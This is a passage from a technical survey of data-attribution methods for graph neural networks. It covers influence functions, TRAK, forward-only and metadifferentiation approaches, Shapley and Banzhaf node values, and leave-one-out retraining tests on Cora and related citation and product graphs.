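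Scores for old queries can need updating too. In a model with $K$ layers, a new node can change the predictions of nodes up to $K+1$ steps away, along with their gradients and propagation effects. Scores for queries farther away remain correct. If $r$ links to $q$ instead of to $i$, the prediction for $q$ rises from 7.5 to 10. Before $r$ arrived, deleting $i$ at prediction time lowered the prediction for $q$ by 1.5, but now it raises the prediction by 0.5.

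Retraining on the enlarged graph changes the weights, the curvature and the training gradients, so every score needs recomputing. An iterative solver can start from the old $s_i$ instead of zero, which saves steps if the weights changed little. Starting from the old $s_i$ may save nothing if a GCN is retrained from new random weights, since training can end at a different minimum. If the new paper also gets a label and joins the training set, there is one more vector to solve for and store.

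### From one query to the next

The stored vectors already provide a rule for every possible query, because each score is a linear function of the query's gradient. Two queries with similar gradients have similar scores:

$$\big|\mathcal{I}(i,q) - \mathcal{I}(i,q')\big| \leq \frac{1}{N}\,\|\nabla f_q - \nabla f_{q'}\|\,\|s_i\|.$$

In SGC, two papers with the same smoothed features have identical label-removal scores for a given class, wherever they are in the graph. Explaining a prediction for a new paper requires no further learning. Another method would be useful only if it reduced storage, avoided computing the query's gradient, or predicted the results of retraining more accurately.

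SGC with a penalty has an even simpler rule, based on the representer point methods that Hammoudeh and Lowd describe. Setting the gradient of the training loss to zero and solving for the weights gives the class scores of any query, leaving aside constant terms:

$$\Theta^\top z_q = \frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_i (z_i^\top z_q)\,(y_i - p_i).$$

Each training node contributes one term, and explaining the prediction for a new paper requires no gradient or linear solve. But a node's term is its share of the current score, and removing the node's label would also change the other terms. The formula also lacks the inverse Hessian, so on Cora every training paper of a class appears to support that class, which is the weakness described earlier.

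#### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear approximation to turn a trained network into a logistic regression, in which each example's features are the derivatives of the network's output on that example. It then applies the one-step Newton formula.

These feature vectors are as long as the list of parameters, so TRAK multiplies each by a random matrix that reduces it to $k$ numbers. Let $\phi_i$ be the compressed vector for training example $i$, $\Phi$ the matrix with these vectors as rows, and $p_i$ the predicted probability of the example's true label. For a single trained model, the score is then

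$$\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

with positive values for examples that support the output. A new query needs one gradient, one random projection and $N$ short dot products. For Reddit with $k = 1{,}000$, the stored vectors would take 0.6 GB instead of 6.3 GB, and the matrix to invert would have 1,000 rows instead of 10,345.

Compression would save little memory on Cora, where the full vectors take only 13 MB. With 140 training nodes, $\Phi^\top\Phi$ also has no inverse if $k$ is above 140, so TRAK would need damping or a very small $k$.

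Another way to compress the gradients is to keep only their components along the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that this made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster, but it discards the flat directions that Wang and colleagues found useful. A random projection favours neither kind of direction. Averaging TRAK or ordinary influence scores over models trained from different random seeds improves the scores but multiplies the storage.

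Park and colleagues compared TRAK with datamodels, which fit a linear predictor to the outputs of many retrained networks. On an image task and a language task, TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster. They also applied TRAK to larger image classifiers, a model that links images with text, and a language model, but not to a graph network.

#### Forward-only attribution

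In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) avoid computing the query's gradient as well. They have in mind a model that answers billions of queries but learned from a limited number of sources, such as newspapers that might be paid when their articles influence an answer. Heavy computation for each source is then acceptable, but even one backward pass per query may be too much computation.

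For each training example, they start from the trained weights and take $T$ steps of gradient descent with the example's weight in the loss raised by a fraction $\varepsilon$. They repeat this with the weight lowered by $\varepsilon$ and store both displacements, $\delta_i^+$ and $\delta_i^-$. For a query, they run the model at the two shifted settings and compute

$$\frac{f_q(\theta_s+\delta_i^+) - f_q(\theta_s+\delta_i^-)}{2\varepsilon/N} \approx -\nabla f_q^\top(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

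Multiplying this by $-1/N$ gives the removal score. The paper's stated target already includes a factor of $1/N$ that this formula lacks, but this does not affect the ranking. Computing only $\delta_i^+$ and using its negative in place of $\delta_i^-$ takes less computation but gives a larger error.

This is the reversed order of calculation with a different solver. The gradient steps build up $(H+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, as LiSSA does, and stopping early limits the result in the same way. The scores improved quickly up to about 200 steps and then levelled off, and a step size of 0.03 was the most stable. In a direction with no curvature, 200 steps of that size multiply the gradient by at most $200 \times 0.03 = 6$, however small the damping, whereas the correct factor with damping of 0.01 would be 100.

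On independent data, each query needs two forward passes for every training example. For Cora's 140 training nodes, that is 280 passes, which is slower than computing one gradient and 140 dot products. But one pass through a GCN gives the class scores of every node in the graph, so the same 280 passes could score the influence of all 140 training nodes on the prediction for every paper, including new ones.

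There is little published evidence. Ma and Nyarko tested a perceptron with 110,000 parameters on handwritten digits, but did not test a graph network. The scores had an LDS of about 0.49, comparable to the best existing methods. Their correlation with leave-one-out retraining was only 0.022, which was the highest in the comparison but too low to be useful for explaining the effect of one example. Storing one displacement for each of the 60,000 training digits would also take 26 GB.

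#### Estimating the whole influence matrix

The methods above start from the final model weights and approximate how they would change. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in 2025, instead differentiates through the entire training run. With the random seed fixed, it gives the exact rate at which a query's output changes as each training example's weight in the loss changes. This rate includes the effects of stopping training early, which make the PBRF differ from retraining. But each query requires its own backward pass through the training run, which takes about as long as training.

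Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of replays by treating the scores as a matrix $Y$, with one row per query and one column per training example. This matrix factors as

$$Y = V^\top J,$$

where $V$ holds the query gradients at the final weights and $J$ records how the final weights respond to each training example's weight. Because differentiation is linear, one replay can measure any weighted combination of the rows of $Y$ instead of a single row. After $R$ such measurements, the method estimates every row by its projection onto the space that the measurements span. It needs one additional pass forward through the training run per replay to calculate these projections.

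Different combinations suit different aims. A method called MAGE chooses them to make the total squared error small, which favours queries with large scores. SPELL gives all queries equal weight and aims for a high LDS. For 500 test images, the results after removing 1% of the training data were:

| Replays | LDS with SPELL | LDS with random combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
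| 500 (exact matrix) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Using a fifth of the replays gives half the accuracy of the exact matrix. For a small language model trained on children's stories, 100 replays gave an LDS of 0.55, compared with 0.995 for the exact matrix. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues did not test graph networks.

Their tests also fixed the set of queries in advance, but the algebra also allows for queries that arrive later. Each forward pass produces a vector with one entry per parameter, and this vector is the same for every query. If we store these vectors along with the measurements, we can find a new query's projection by computing only its gradient and $R$ dot products. We don't know how accurate this would be for queries unlike the original ones.

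With only 140 training nodes, sketching is unnecessary. Each forward pass through the training run gives one column of $J$, so 140 passes give the whole matrix. For the GCN on Cora, the matrix would take 13 MB, the same as the vectors $s_i$, and each new query would again need one gradient and 140 dot products. The scores would reflect the original training run instead of local changes around the final weights, but they would still use a linear estimate of what happens when a node's weight falls from one to zero.

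### Dynamic Shapley values on Cora

In *Dynamic Shapley Computation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested D-Shap, a method for estimating Shapley values for new queries, on a graph network. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a training node over all subsets of the other training nodes, with equal weight for each subset size. D-Shap keeps a matrix with a row for each training node and a column for each query. It fills in a new query's column with a weighted average of the columns of similar queries.

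On a graph, the similarity of two queries depends on where their information can come from. For each query, D-Shap uses a random walk that often returns to the query, and records how much time the walk spends at each training node. Two queries are close if these records overlap and the queries have the same label. For a new paper with no known label, one would have to use the predicted class instead. Yang and colleagues prove that the interpolation error is small if every model trained on a subset of the data responds similarly to nearby queries.

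They used a two-layer GCN on Cora with 1,708 training nodes and 1,000 held-out nodes, and took long runs of random sampling as the reference. The table gives rank correlations with that reference and the time for each new query, excluding the time to train the learned predictors or build D-Shap's matrix:

| Method | Rank correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from scratch (TMC-Shapley) | 0.788 | 36 hours |
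| D-Shap | 0.532 | 1.2 milliseconds |
| Learned predictor (Fast-DataShapley) | 0.030 | 71 milliseconds |
| Learned predictor (Amortized-S) | −0.002 | 82 milliseconds |

Of the five tasks, D-Shap's correlation for new queries was lowest on Cora. When it measured similarity by node features instead of the graph, the correlation was −0.003. For citation networks, then, a new paper's position in the graph predicts its Shapley values better than its words do.

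The graph can also gain training nodes. D-Shap then updates only the queries whose two-step neighbourhoods contain the new node. This took about four minutes per new node, compared with eight days for the reference method, and the rank correlation was 0.705. The correlation fell to 0.308 when D-Shap instead used feature similarity to choose which queries to update.

These updates assume that a training node has no value for a query more than two steps away. In a two-layer GCN, messages from such a node cannot reach the query, but the node can still affect it through the learned weights, which all nodes share. Yang and colleagues prove a bound that assumes rather than shows that distant nodes matter only slightly. The comparison also leaves out entries with a reference value below 0.001, because random error dominates them. Many distant training nodes may fall in this group, and their effects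 could still add up. D-Shap is therefore better suited to finding influential nodes nearby than to tracing a parameter shift across the graph.

#### Learned predictors

A neural network could in principle learn to predict influence scores from a description of the training node and the query. No one appears to have published such a predictor for graph nodes. The two closest methods, both in the table above, predict Shapley values instead. Amortized-S feeds the query and the training node as a pair into a small network, and Fast-DataShapley learns a function of the query's features and label. Training Fast-DataShapley on Cora took more than ten hours.

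Learning may still be possible despite their failure. Yang and colleagues attribute it to the assumption that queries with similar features have similar values, and D-Shap failed just as badly when it relied on features. A predictor that also used the query's neighbourhood might do better, but nobody seems to have tested one. For label removal with a small training set, it would have to compete with a formula that needs only one gradient and a few dot products.

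### Neighbour values and representative nodes

Some methods for graph networks generalise to unseen nodes but do not measure how training nodes affect the model's weights. For example, SGUL, from *Shapley-Guided Utility Learning for Effective Graph Inference Data Valuation*, assigns values to the neighbours of test nodes while keeping the weights fixed.

Because the test labels are unknown, SGUL learns to estimate accuracy from signs such as the model's confidence, the similarity of linked nodes and the distance between test and training representations. It learns the weights of these signs on a validation graph with known labels, then applies them to a different test graph. If the estimate $\hat U$ is a weighted sum of the signs, a neighbour's Shapley value is the same weighted sum of its Shapley values for the separate signs:

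$$\phi_i(\hat U) = w^\top\psi_i.$$

SGUL can therefore fit $w$ directly to the known Shapley values on the validation graph. This worked better than fitting $w$ to accuracy in 10 of 14 dataset-model combinations. The tests included SGC and GCN models, as well as graphs that were absent during training, so SGUL is a clear example of a learned rule that transfers to new nodes.

The SGUL paper's main test removes the most valuable neighbours first and tracks the model's accuracy. The paper states that accuracy should fall quickly, but it also presents SGUL's higher accuracy as nodes are removed as a strength, so the curves are worth checking before relying on its summary. The values measure only the propagation effect, so a training node outside the test nodes' neighbourhoods receives no value, even if its label strongly affected the weights.

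GnnXemplar (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains a prediction by comparing the new node with representative training nodes, called exemplars. To find exemplars, it compares training nodes by the vectors that the trained network assigns to them. A good exemplar is one of the nearest neighbours of many other training nodes with the same predicted class. The method chooses exemplars one at a time so that together they cover as many training nodes as possible, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

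For each exemplar, a language model writes a short program that should return "true" for the nodes the exemplar represents and "false" for others. The method tests the program, feeds the errors back for revision, and translates the final version into ordinary language. A rule for fraudulent accounts might mention small average payments, more than ten transactions a week and a transaction frequency unlike that of most neighbours. The method explains an unseen node with the rule of the exemplar that the node most resembles. In a study with 60 participants, people preferred these written rules to pictures of subgraphs.

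An exemplar need not have influenced the prediction. It lies among many similar nodes, so the model would probably learn much the same pattern without its label. If the model also classifies it correctly with near certainty, its label-removal score is close to zero. A mislabelled paper with unusual features can affect the weights a lot, but it is a poor exemplar because it represents few other nodes.

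## Tests against retraining one node at a time

Influence scores estimate how a model's output would change if a node were removed, so the direct way to test them is to remove nodes and retrain. A researcher trains a model on the full graph and computes a score for each candidate node. The researcher then retrains the model once per candidate, leaving out only that node and keeping all other settings the same, and subtracts the original output from the new one. The usual summary is the correlation between the estimated and actual changes across nodes.

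The comparison is fair only if the influence score and the retraining test use the same kind of removal. In the earlier example of three nodes in a line, removing the middle node's label and deleting the node from the training graph had opposite effects, so a score that perfectly predicted the effect of removing the label would fail a test that deletes whole nodes. The retrained model must also make its prediction on the graph that the score assumes, with or without the node.

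### The test on SGC

Chen and colleagues tested their formulas for SGC by removing a training node's loss term, an edge, or a whole training node with its edges. After each removal they retrained the model and recorded the change in total cross-entropy loss. They measured this loss over the validation papers on three citation graphs, then repeated the test on three medium-sized graphs using the loss over the test nodes. One of the medium-sized graphs links Wikipedia articles about computer science, and the other two link Amazon products that customers often buy together.

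| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Training nodes | Nodes in the measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 140 | 500 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 120 | 500 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 60 | 500 |
| Wiki-CS | 11,701 | 216,123 | 250 | 5,847 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 245,861 | 200 | 13,252 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 119,081 | 160 | 7,250 |

On the three citation graphs, Spearman's rank correlation between estimated and actual changes ranged from 0.847 to 0.981, where 1 means the two lists have the same order and values close to 0 mean their orders are unrelated. This range covers all three kinds of removal, so the correlation for deleting whole training nodes was at least 0.847 on each graph. Retraining for every edge in the medium-sized graphs would have taken too long, so Chen and colleagues sampled 10,000 edges from each and again found high correlations. Correlations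 were also high when they added 10,000 artificial edges to each citation graph, one at a time.

The correlation on Citeseer fell as the penalty on large weights weakened. That experiment covered only edges, so it does not show how quickly node estimates lose accuracy.

Retraining SGC is fast enough to be a practical alternative to estimating influence. On Cora, retraining without one edge took 0.07 seconds. Doing this for every edge took about six minutes, compared with 25 seconds for the influence estimates. If removing a node takes as long as removing an edge, retraining without each of the 140 training nodes would take about ten seconds.

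### What the correlations leave open

#### One total instead of many predictions

A total loss can hide errors in the scores for individual queries. Suppose removing a node raises the loss on one paper by 0.3 and lowers it on another by 0.1. An estimate of +0.1 for each paper gives the correct total, but it is too small for the first paper and has the wrong sign for the second.

The same problem is visible in the formula. If $F$ is the total loss over the validation papers, the score for removing node $i$ from training is

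$$\mathcal{I}(i, F) = \nabla F(\hat\theta)^\top\,\widehat{\Delta\theta}_i,$$

where $\widehat{\Delta\theta}_i$ is the estimated shift in the weights. The test therefore checks the estimated shift in only one direction, that of $\nabla F$, although SGC on Cora has 10,038 weights. An error at right angles to $\nabla F$ leaves the score for the total unchanged but can alter the score for any single paper. Measuring each of the 500 validation papers separately would check up to 500 directions and would need no further retraining.

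#### Labelled nodes only

The node-deletion test covered only training nodes. On Cora, this left out the 2,568 papers without training labels, whose deletion would affect the weights only by changing other papers' features. Deleting a training node also removes its loss term, and the ordinary influence function already estimates the effect of that. A high correlation for training nodes may therefore depend little on the part of the formula that deals with changed neighbours. The edge test is better evidence for that part, because removing an edge removes no loss term.

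Chen and colleagues also do not specify whether they computed the validation loss on the full graph or on the graph without the removed node. Their formula estimates only the parameter shift, so it would be a fair estimate for the full graph but would omit the propagation effect for the smaller one.

#### Errors of scale

Rank correlation ignores the size of the estimates. In the earlier path $a - b - c$, the graph formula ranked all four removals correctly while overstating some effects up to fourfold. Pearson's correlation does use the sizes, but it is still 0.93 in that example. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues removed up to 350 random edges from Cora at once, the correlation stayed high, but the estimates increasingly understated the actual changes. A test should therefore also report the typical ratio of estimated to actual change, especially if users will read a score as an amount.

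#### A model with one answer

Retraining SGC without a given node has one correct result, whereas in an ordinary graph network the random seed can affect the result more than removing the node does.

### Separating one node's effect from the random seed

A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Wang and colleagues define the expected leave-one-out effect as an average over seeds. With $S$ seeds, its estimate is

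$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[f\big(\theta_{-i}^{(s)}\big) - f\big(\theta^{(s)}\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta^{(s)}$ and $\theta_{-i}^{(s)}$ are the weights trained with seed $s$, with and without example $i$. They warn that the effect of removing a single example is so noisy that a stable estimate may need an extremely large number of runs.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows the problem in a small perceptron that predicts the strength of concrete. The researchers removed one training example at a time, retrained the model with many seeds, and compared its outputs on a fixed query. The outputs varied widely between seeds, and their distribution was nearly the same whichever example was missing, so the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to 0. A clear correlation appeared when the researchers averaged over a very large number of seeds. The near-zero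 result came from noise in the reference values and did not show that the estimates were wrong.

Pairing the runs can reduce this noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the query's output between seeds, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the outputs of the full and reduced models when both use the same seed. If both models vary equally, the standard error of the average difference is

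$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{S}}.$$

Suppose a class probability varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and removing a node changes it by 0.002. To reduce the standard error to 0.001, half the size of the effect, unpaired runs need 800 seeds, while paired runs with $\rho = 0.95$ need 40. Pairing helps less if the small change in the data sends the two training runs towards different minima, because this lowers $\rho$.

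One can also keep a single seed and study only the resulting model. *MAGIC* (2025) calls this single-model attribution, which aims to predict how one specific model would have behaved if its training data had been different. This suits someone investigating a classifier already in use, provided they can repeat its training exactly. The result may not hold for another model trained on the same data, so it reveals less about the node's general value.

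### The paired-seed test in LoRIF

The leave-one-out test in *LoRIF* combines pairing with averaging. LoRIF is an influence method for language models that compresses training gradients to save storage. The researchers trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on 1,024 passages of Wikipedia text. They chose 50 of these passages at random for removal before computing any scores, so the test did not favour passages with large estimated effects. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one passage missing, which gives the 2,550 runs mentioned earlier.

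For each seed, all 51 runs had the same starting weights, data order and division into batches. When the researchers removed a passage, they left its batch with seven passages instead of eight so that later batches stayed the same. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used only computations that give identical results when repeated.

They measured the change in loss on 487 separate passages and averaged it over the seeds. They averaged the influence scores over the 50 full models in the same way. For each query they then calculated the rank correlation over the 50 removals, and finally averaged the 487 correlations:

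| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA, the earlier method it builds on | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

These correlations are far below those for SGC, but identifying which training examples mattered to a particular query is a harder and more useful task. The correlations show that influence scores in a non-convex network contain some information about the effect of removing a single training example, but too little to rank the examples reliably for any one query.

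The intervals come from resampling the queries, so they do not include the uncertainty from having only 50 removals and 50 seeds. Noise that remains after averaging also limits the correlation that any method can reach. If half the variance in the measured effects were noise, even perfect estimates would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$. One could estimate this limit by splitting the seeds in half and comparing the effects measured in each half.

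### Tests on graph networks

No published test appears to compare influence scores for a single node's prediction in a non-convex graph network against the results of leave-one-out retraining. The three closest studies each measured a different output or a different kind of removal.

Kumar and Hemachandra tested whether the estimates still work when training has not reached a minimum. They removed single training nodes from a GCN and compared the predicted change in validation loss with the actual change. The correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 across several runs, which is encouraging, though a convex model would have avoided this variation between runs. Validation loss is again a total over many nodes, so the result has the same limitation as the one for SGC.

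*Interpreting Unfairness in Graph Neural Networks via Training Node Attribution* covers node deletion in GCNs with one message-passing layer. The researchers measured the difference in predicted probabilities between two groups of people, such as people of different races. They used probabilities because deleting one node rarely changes any predicted class. Most single nodes still had a very small estimated effect, so the researchers deleted sets of nodes instead, choosing the sets with the largest estimated total effects. The Pearson correlation between estimated and actual changes was above 0.9 on all four datasets.

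That figure is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for single nodes. The sets varied in size, and a larger set tends to have both a larger estimated effect and a larger actual one. This alone can produce a high correlation, even if the scores within each set are inaccurate. The drop in correlation when the researchers left out the changed losses of neighbouring training nodes is more informative. It supports including those terms in a GCN, as the derivation for SGC does.

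The results for edges were less encouraging when Heo and colleagues retrained a four-layer GCN from its original starting weights. The earlier graph formula's estimates had correlations with the retrained results of only 0.09 for over-squashing and 0.14 for Dirichlet energy. These figures are not directly comparable with Kumar and Hemachandra's, because over-squashing and Dirichlet energy are not losses and the test changed edges instead of removing nodes. Heo and colleagues tested their own formula only against the PBRF.

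#### What a test on Cora would take

The missing test is practical for a small graph. With 50 seeds, removing each of Cora's 140 training labels in turn, plus training a baseline with all of them, takes $50 \times 141 = 7{,}050$ runs. At the four seconds per run that Kipf and Welling reported for a GCN, that is about eight hours. Deleting each of the 2,708 papers instead takes 135,450 runs, or just over six days on one machine. Every run gives predictions for all the remaining papers, so a separate correlation can be computed for each of the 1,000 test papers without more training.

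Pairing runs by seed is easier than for a language model in one respect, because a standard GCN processes the whole graph at every step and has no batch order to preserve. But deleting a node interferes with dropout. Removing its row from the feature matrix shifts the random numbers assigned to the other nodes, so two runs with the same seed no longer disable the same parts of the network. Cutting all the node's edges and removing its loss term, but leaving its row in place, avoids this problem. An isolated node sends no messages, so the other nodes' predictions are the same as if it had been deleted.

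## Tests by use, and the value of nodes in groups

A node's effect on a model depends on which other nodes are present. Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of removing one node while all the others remain, and influence scores estimate this effect. But users often act on many nodes at once, such as when they delete every suspicious label. A node's average effect across many subsets of the data can then be a better guide than its effect in the full dataset.

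### Two duplicate nodes

Suppose training nodes A and B have the same features, links and label, and no other training node belongs to their class. A model trained with at least one of them classifies a query correctly (scored 1), while a model trained with neither gets it wrong (scored 0). Removing only one of the nodes changes nothing, because the other provides the same information. The two single-node effects therefore add up to zero, but removing both nodes lowers the score from 1 to 0.

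Adding the effects of individual nodes can also overstate their joint effect. If the model needs both nodes to classify the query correctly, removing either one lowers the score by 1, so the sum is 2. Removing both also lowers the score by only 1.

A smooth loss does not prevent this error. Let A and B each have the smoothed feature 1 and the label 1, and let a model with a single weight $w$ minimise

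$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}w^2.$$

The best weight is $2/2.1 = 0.952$. With one node it is $1/1.1 = 0.909$, and with neither it is 0.

| Removed | Actual change in $w$ | Influence estimate | Newton steps for single nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | −0.043 | −0.023 | −0.043 |
| Both | −0.952 | −0.045 (sum) | −0.087 (sum) |

The summed influence scores are 21 times smaller than the joint effect, because the influence formula divides by the curvature with both nodes present (2.1) instead of the curvature without them (0.1). The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins adds a separate Newton step for each node, so it corrects the single removals but not the joint one. One Newton step for the pair gives the exact joint effect, −0.952.

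### Averaging over subsets

Let $D$ be the set of nodes under study and $u(S)$ the utility of a subset $S$, such as the test accuracy of a model trained on it or the margin for one query. Several data values have the form

$$\phi(i) = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} q(S)\,\big[u(S\cup\{i\}) - u(S)\big],$$

where the weights $q(S)$ add up to 1. A positive value marks a node that helps. The methods differ only in their weights, but the choice matters when nodes are redundant. The last two columns apply the earlier example to a class with two or ten interchangeable training nodes:

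| Value | Weights | Each of 2 duplicates | Each of 10 duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all the weight on the full set | 0 | 0 |
| Data Shapley | equal weight for each subset size | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Data Banzhaf | equal weight for each subset | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, $\alpha = 0.1$ | each other node present with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.39 |

Unlike Banzhaf values, Shapley values always add up to the utility of the full set, which makes them suitable for dividing a payment among data providers. Most subsets of a large set contain about half its members, so a node with nine duplicates seldom makes a difference, and its ordinary Banzhaf value is close to zero. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the subsets smaller, so redundant nodes get more credit.

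Computing any of the three averages exactly means training a model for every subset, or $2^n$ models for $n$ nodes, so researchers sample subsets instead. The Banzhaf value $\phi(i)$ can be estimated as the average utility of the sampled subsets that contain node $i$ minus the average utility of those that don't, so every trained model improves the estimate for every node. The usual Shapley estimate adds nodes one by one in random order, and each trained model improves the estimate only for the node just added. With 50,000 trained models and 2,810 nodes, this gives about 18 measurements per node.

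Datamodels reach similar values by regression. They predict the utility of a subset from a list of ones and zeros that records which nodes it contains:

$$\hat u(S) = b + \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the value of node $i$. If each node is present with probability one half and the regression has no penalty, the coefficients equal the Banzhaf values.

The LDS, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs for new subsets, can test any of these values. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its nodes' values. Influence scores can take the same test if one starts from the full model's output and adds the scores of the missing nodes:

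$$\hat f(S) = f(\hat\theta) + \sum_{i \notin S}\mathcal{I}(i,q).$$

A high LDS requires scores that work well in combination, whereas a leave-one-out test checks them one at a time.

#### PC-Winter

PC-Winter restricts the orders in which nodes can join, to match how messages travel. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* builds a tree rooted at each labelled node, with its neighbours below it and their neighbours below them. Each appearance of a node counts as a separate player. A player can join only after the player above it, because its message would otherwise have no route to the labelled node. Once a player joins, all the players below it must join before any other branch starts.

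A labelled node with two neighbours, each with one further neighbour, gives five players. They have 120 possible orders, but only two satisfy both rules. PC-Winter averages each player's contribution to accuracy over the permitted orders, then combines these averages into values for nodes and edges.

### A comparison of node values on graphs

Antonelli and Bojchevski compared leave-one-out, Shapley, weighted Banzhaf, datamodel and PC-Winter values with two simple baselines, random values and each node's number of links. The six main graphs were Cora ML (related to Cora, with 2,810 nodes in its largest connected part), Citeseer, PubMed, CoPhysics (the largest, with 34,493 nodes), Amazon Photo and Amazon Computers. Each had 20 training labels per class. The models were SGC, a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

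The study took over 2,500 hours of computing and produced more than 10 terabytes of raw data. Every method except leave-one-out could train on 50,000 subsets. For weighted Banzhaf values and datamodels, each node under study had a 10% chance of being in a subset. When all nodes were candidates, a subset of Cora ML therefore held only about 281 nodes, and its model trained quickly. Weighted Banzhaf values for a GCN took 24 minutes on the cluster, and leave-one-out values took 15.

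#### Removing the nodes with the highest values

The main test removed up to 500 nodes, starting with the highest-valued, and tracked the accuracy of the retrained model. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall steeply early on. Weighted Banzhaf values and datamodels consistently produced the steepest falls, although datamodels ran out of memory on some of the larger graphs. Leave-one-out and Shapley values did no better than random values or link counts on the larger graphs.

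PC-Winter, the only method in the comparison designed for graphs, ranked in between. Antonelli and Bojchevski also tuned a variant to sample more orders, which did better than the default settings. The variant beat Shapley values and was more competitive on large graphs such as PubMed and CoPhysics, but still trailed the two leading methods. PC-Winter's developers designed it for the inductive setting, so they did not choose its defaults for this task.

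The leading methods also had an advantage from tuning, because the 10% inclusion rate was chosen from ten tried in this same removal test on Cora ML. But tests on the other graphs used that rate without further tuning and ranked the methods similarly. The two leading methods also produced the largest falls on Texas and Wisconsin, two small web graphs where most links join pages of different classes.

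Shapley values seem to have done poorly because of how they were estimated. Adding nodes one by one produces many tiny graphs from which a model can learn little. The Shapley ranking improved when the researchers added another 10% of the nodes to each subset as context.

#### Predictions that depend on few nodes

The support of a prediction is the smallest set of nodes whose removal makes the model misclassify the query. Finding it exactly is impractical, so Antonelli and Bojchevski used each method's values to choose which nodes to remove, and took the smallest set that any method found. For more than half of the nodes tested with SGC on Cora ML, removing 15 or fewer others caused a misclassification. These sizes are upper bounds, since a smaller set might also work.

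Fifteen nodes is only about 0.5% of the graph, but removing them could take away three quarters of a class's labels, because the sets could include training nodes and each class had only 20. The predictions may therefore be less fragile than the 0.5% figure suggests. The result held whether or not the removed nodes were put back for prediction, so the loss of the query's own neighbours cannot fully explain it.

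Single removals are a poor guide here partly because training nodes are redundant. Training nodes of the same class affected other nodes' margins in very similar ways, usually raising them within the class and lowering them elsewhere. A node also tended to matter less if its class was large. Nodes of the same class are partial duplicates, so removing one leaves others that support the same prediction.

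#### Finding wrong labels

To test whether the method could detect wrong labels, the researchers corrupted 14 of Cora ML's 140 training labels (10%), then ranked the training nodes by each node's value for its own prediction. A model trained with a mislabelled node can memorise the wrong label, while a model trained without it tends to predict the true class from similar nodes. Including the node therefore changes the margin for the wrong label a lot, which gives the node a high value. This test uses the learning signal because a node removed for training has to be put back in the graph before the model can predict its class.

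Weighted Banzhaf values and datamodels put most of the 14 mislabelled nodes at the top of the ranking and did better than the other methods. A random choice of 14 nodes would contain 1.4 mislabelled ones on average. Finding mislabelled nodes requires a clear gap between their scores and those of correctly labelled nodes, but not accurate effect sizes or a reliable order among the correctly labelled nodes.

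#### What the comparison implies for influence functions

Antonelli and Bojchevski left out the influence-function method of Chen and colleagues because it approximates leave-one-out values, which their comparison already included. Their results therefore apply to influence functions only indirectly. Even an influence function that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each node individually would share the weakness of leave-one-out values when nodes are redundant.

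The removal test for the GCN measured the change in test accuracy, averaged over ten training runs, or five on larger graphs. Cora ML has about 2,500 test nodes, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by 0.04 percentage points, and random variation between runs could hide the effect of most nodes. An influence score for the loss would avoid this noise because it is continuous and does not compare separate training runs. It might therefore rank nodes better than the measured leave-one-out values it is meant to approximate.

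Noise cannot explain all of leave-one-out's failures, though. The SGC experiments used an exact least-squares formula, which gives the same weights every time, and the support test used continuous margins. Leave-one-out values still failed to find small supports when the removed nodes stayed out of the graph during prediction. Only weighted Banzhaf values and datamodels gave reasonable answers. A direct comparison with influence scores would be easy to add for SGC, because the scores need no further retraining and the removal tests already exist.

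LDS results are also missing for influence functions. For the two leading methods, the score rose with the number of sampled subsets and was reasonable at 10,000. When the test subsets contained more of the graph than the 10% used to compute the values, datamodels became less accurate, while weighted Banzhaf values held up best. Values that work for small subsets can thus be worse at predicting the effect of removing a few nodes from a nearly complete graph. Influence scores start from the complete graph, so they might predict such removals better and do worse on small subsets.

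### Removing training nodes with high influence scores

Chen and colleagues did test influence scores by removing groups. They ranked the training nodes by how much each removal should raise the validation loss, then removed the top 5%, 10% or 15% and retrained a GCN. The scores came from SGC, which served as a convex stand-in for the GCN. The table gives the GCN's test accuracy in per cent, averaged over 25 runs:

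| Graph | No removal | Influence, 5% | Influence, 10% | Influence, 15% | Links, 15% | Random, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.1 | 74.7 | 59.8 | 57.9 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Citeseer | 70.1 | 69.5 | 65.5 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 69.2 |
| Pubmed | 79.8 | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 77.3 |

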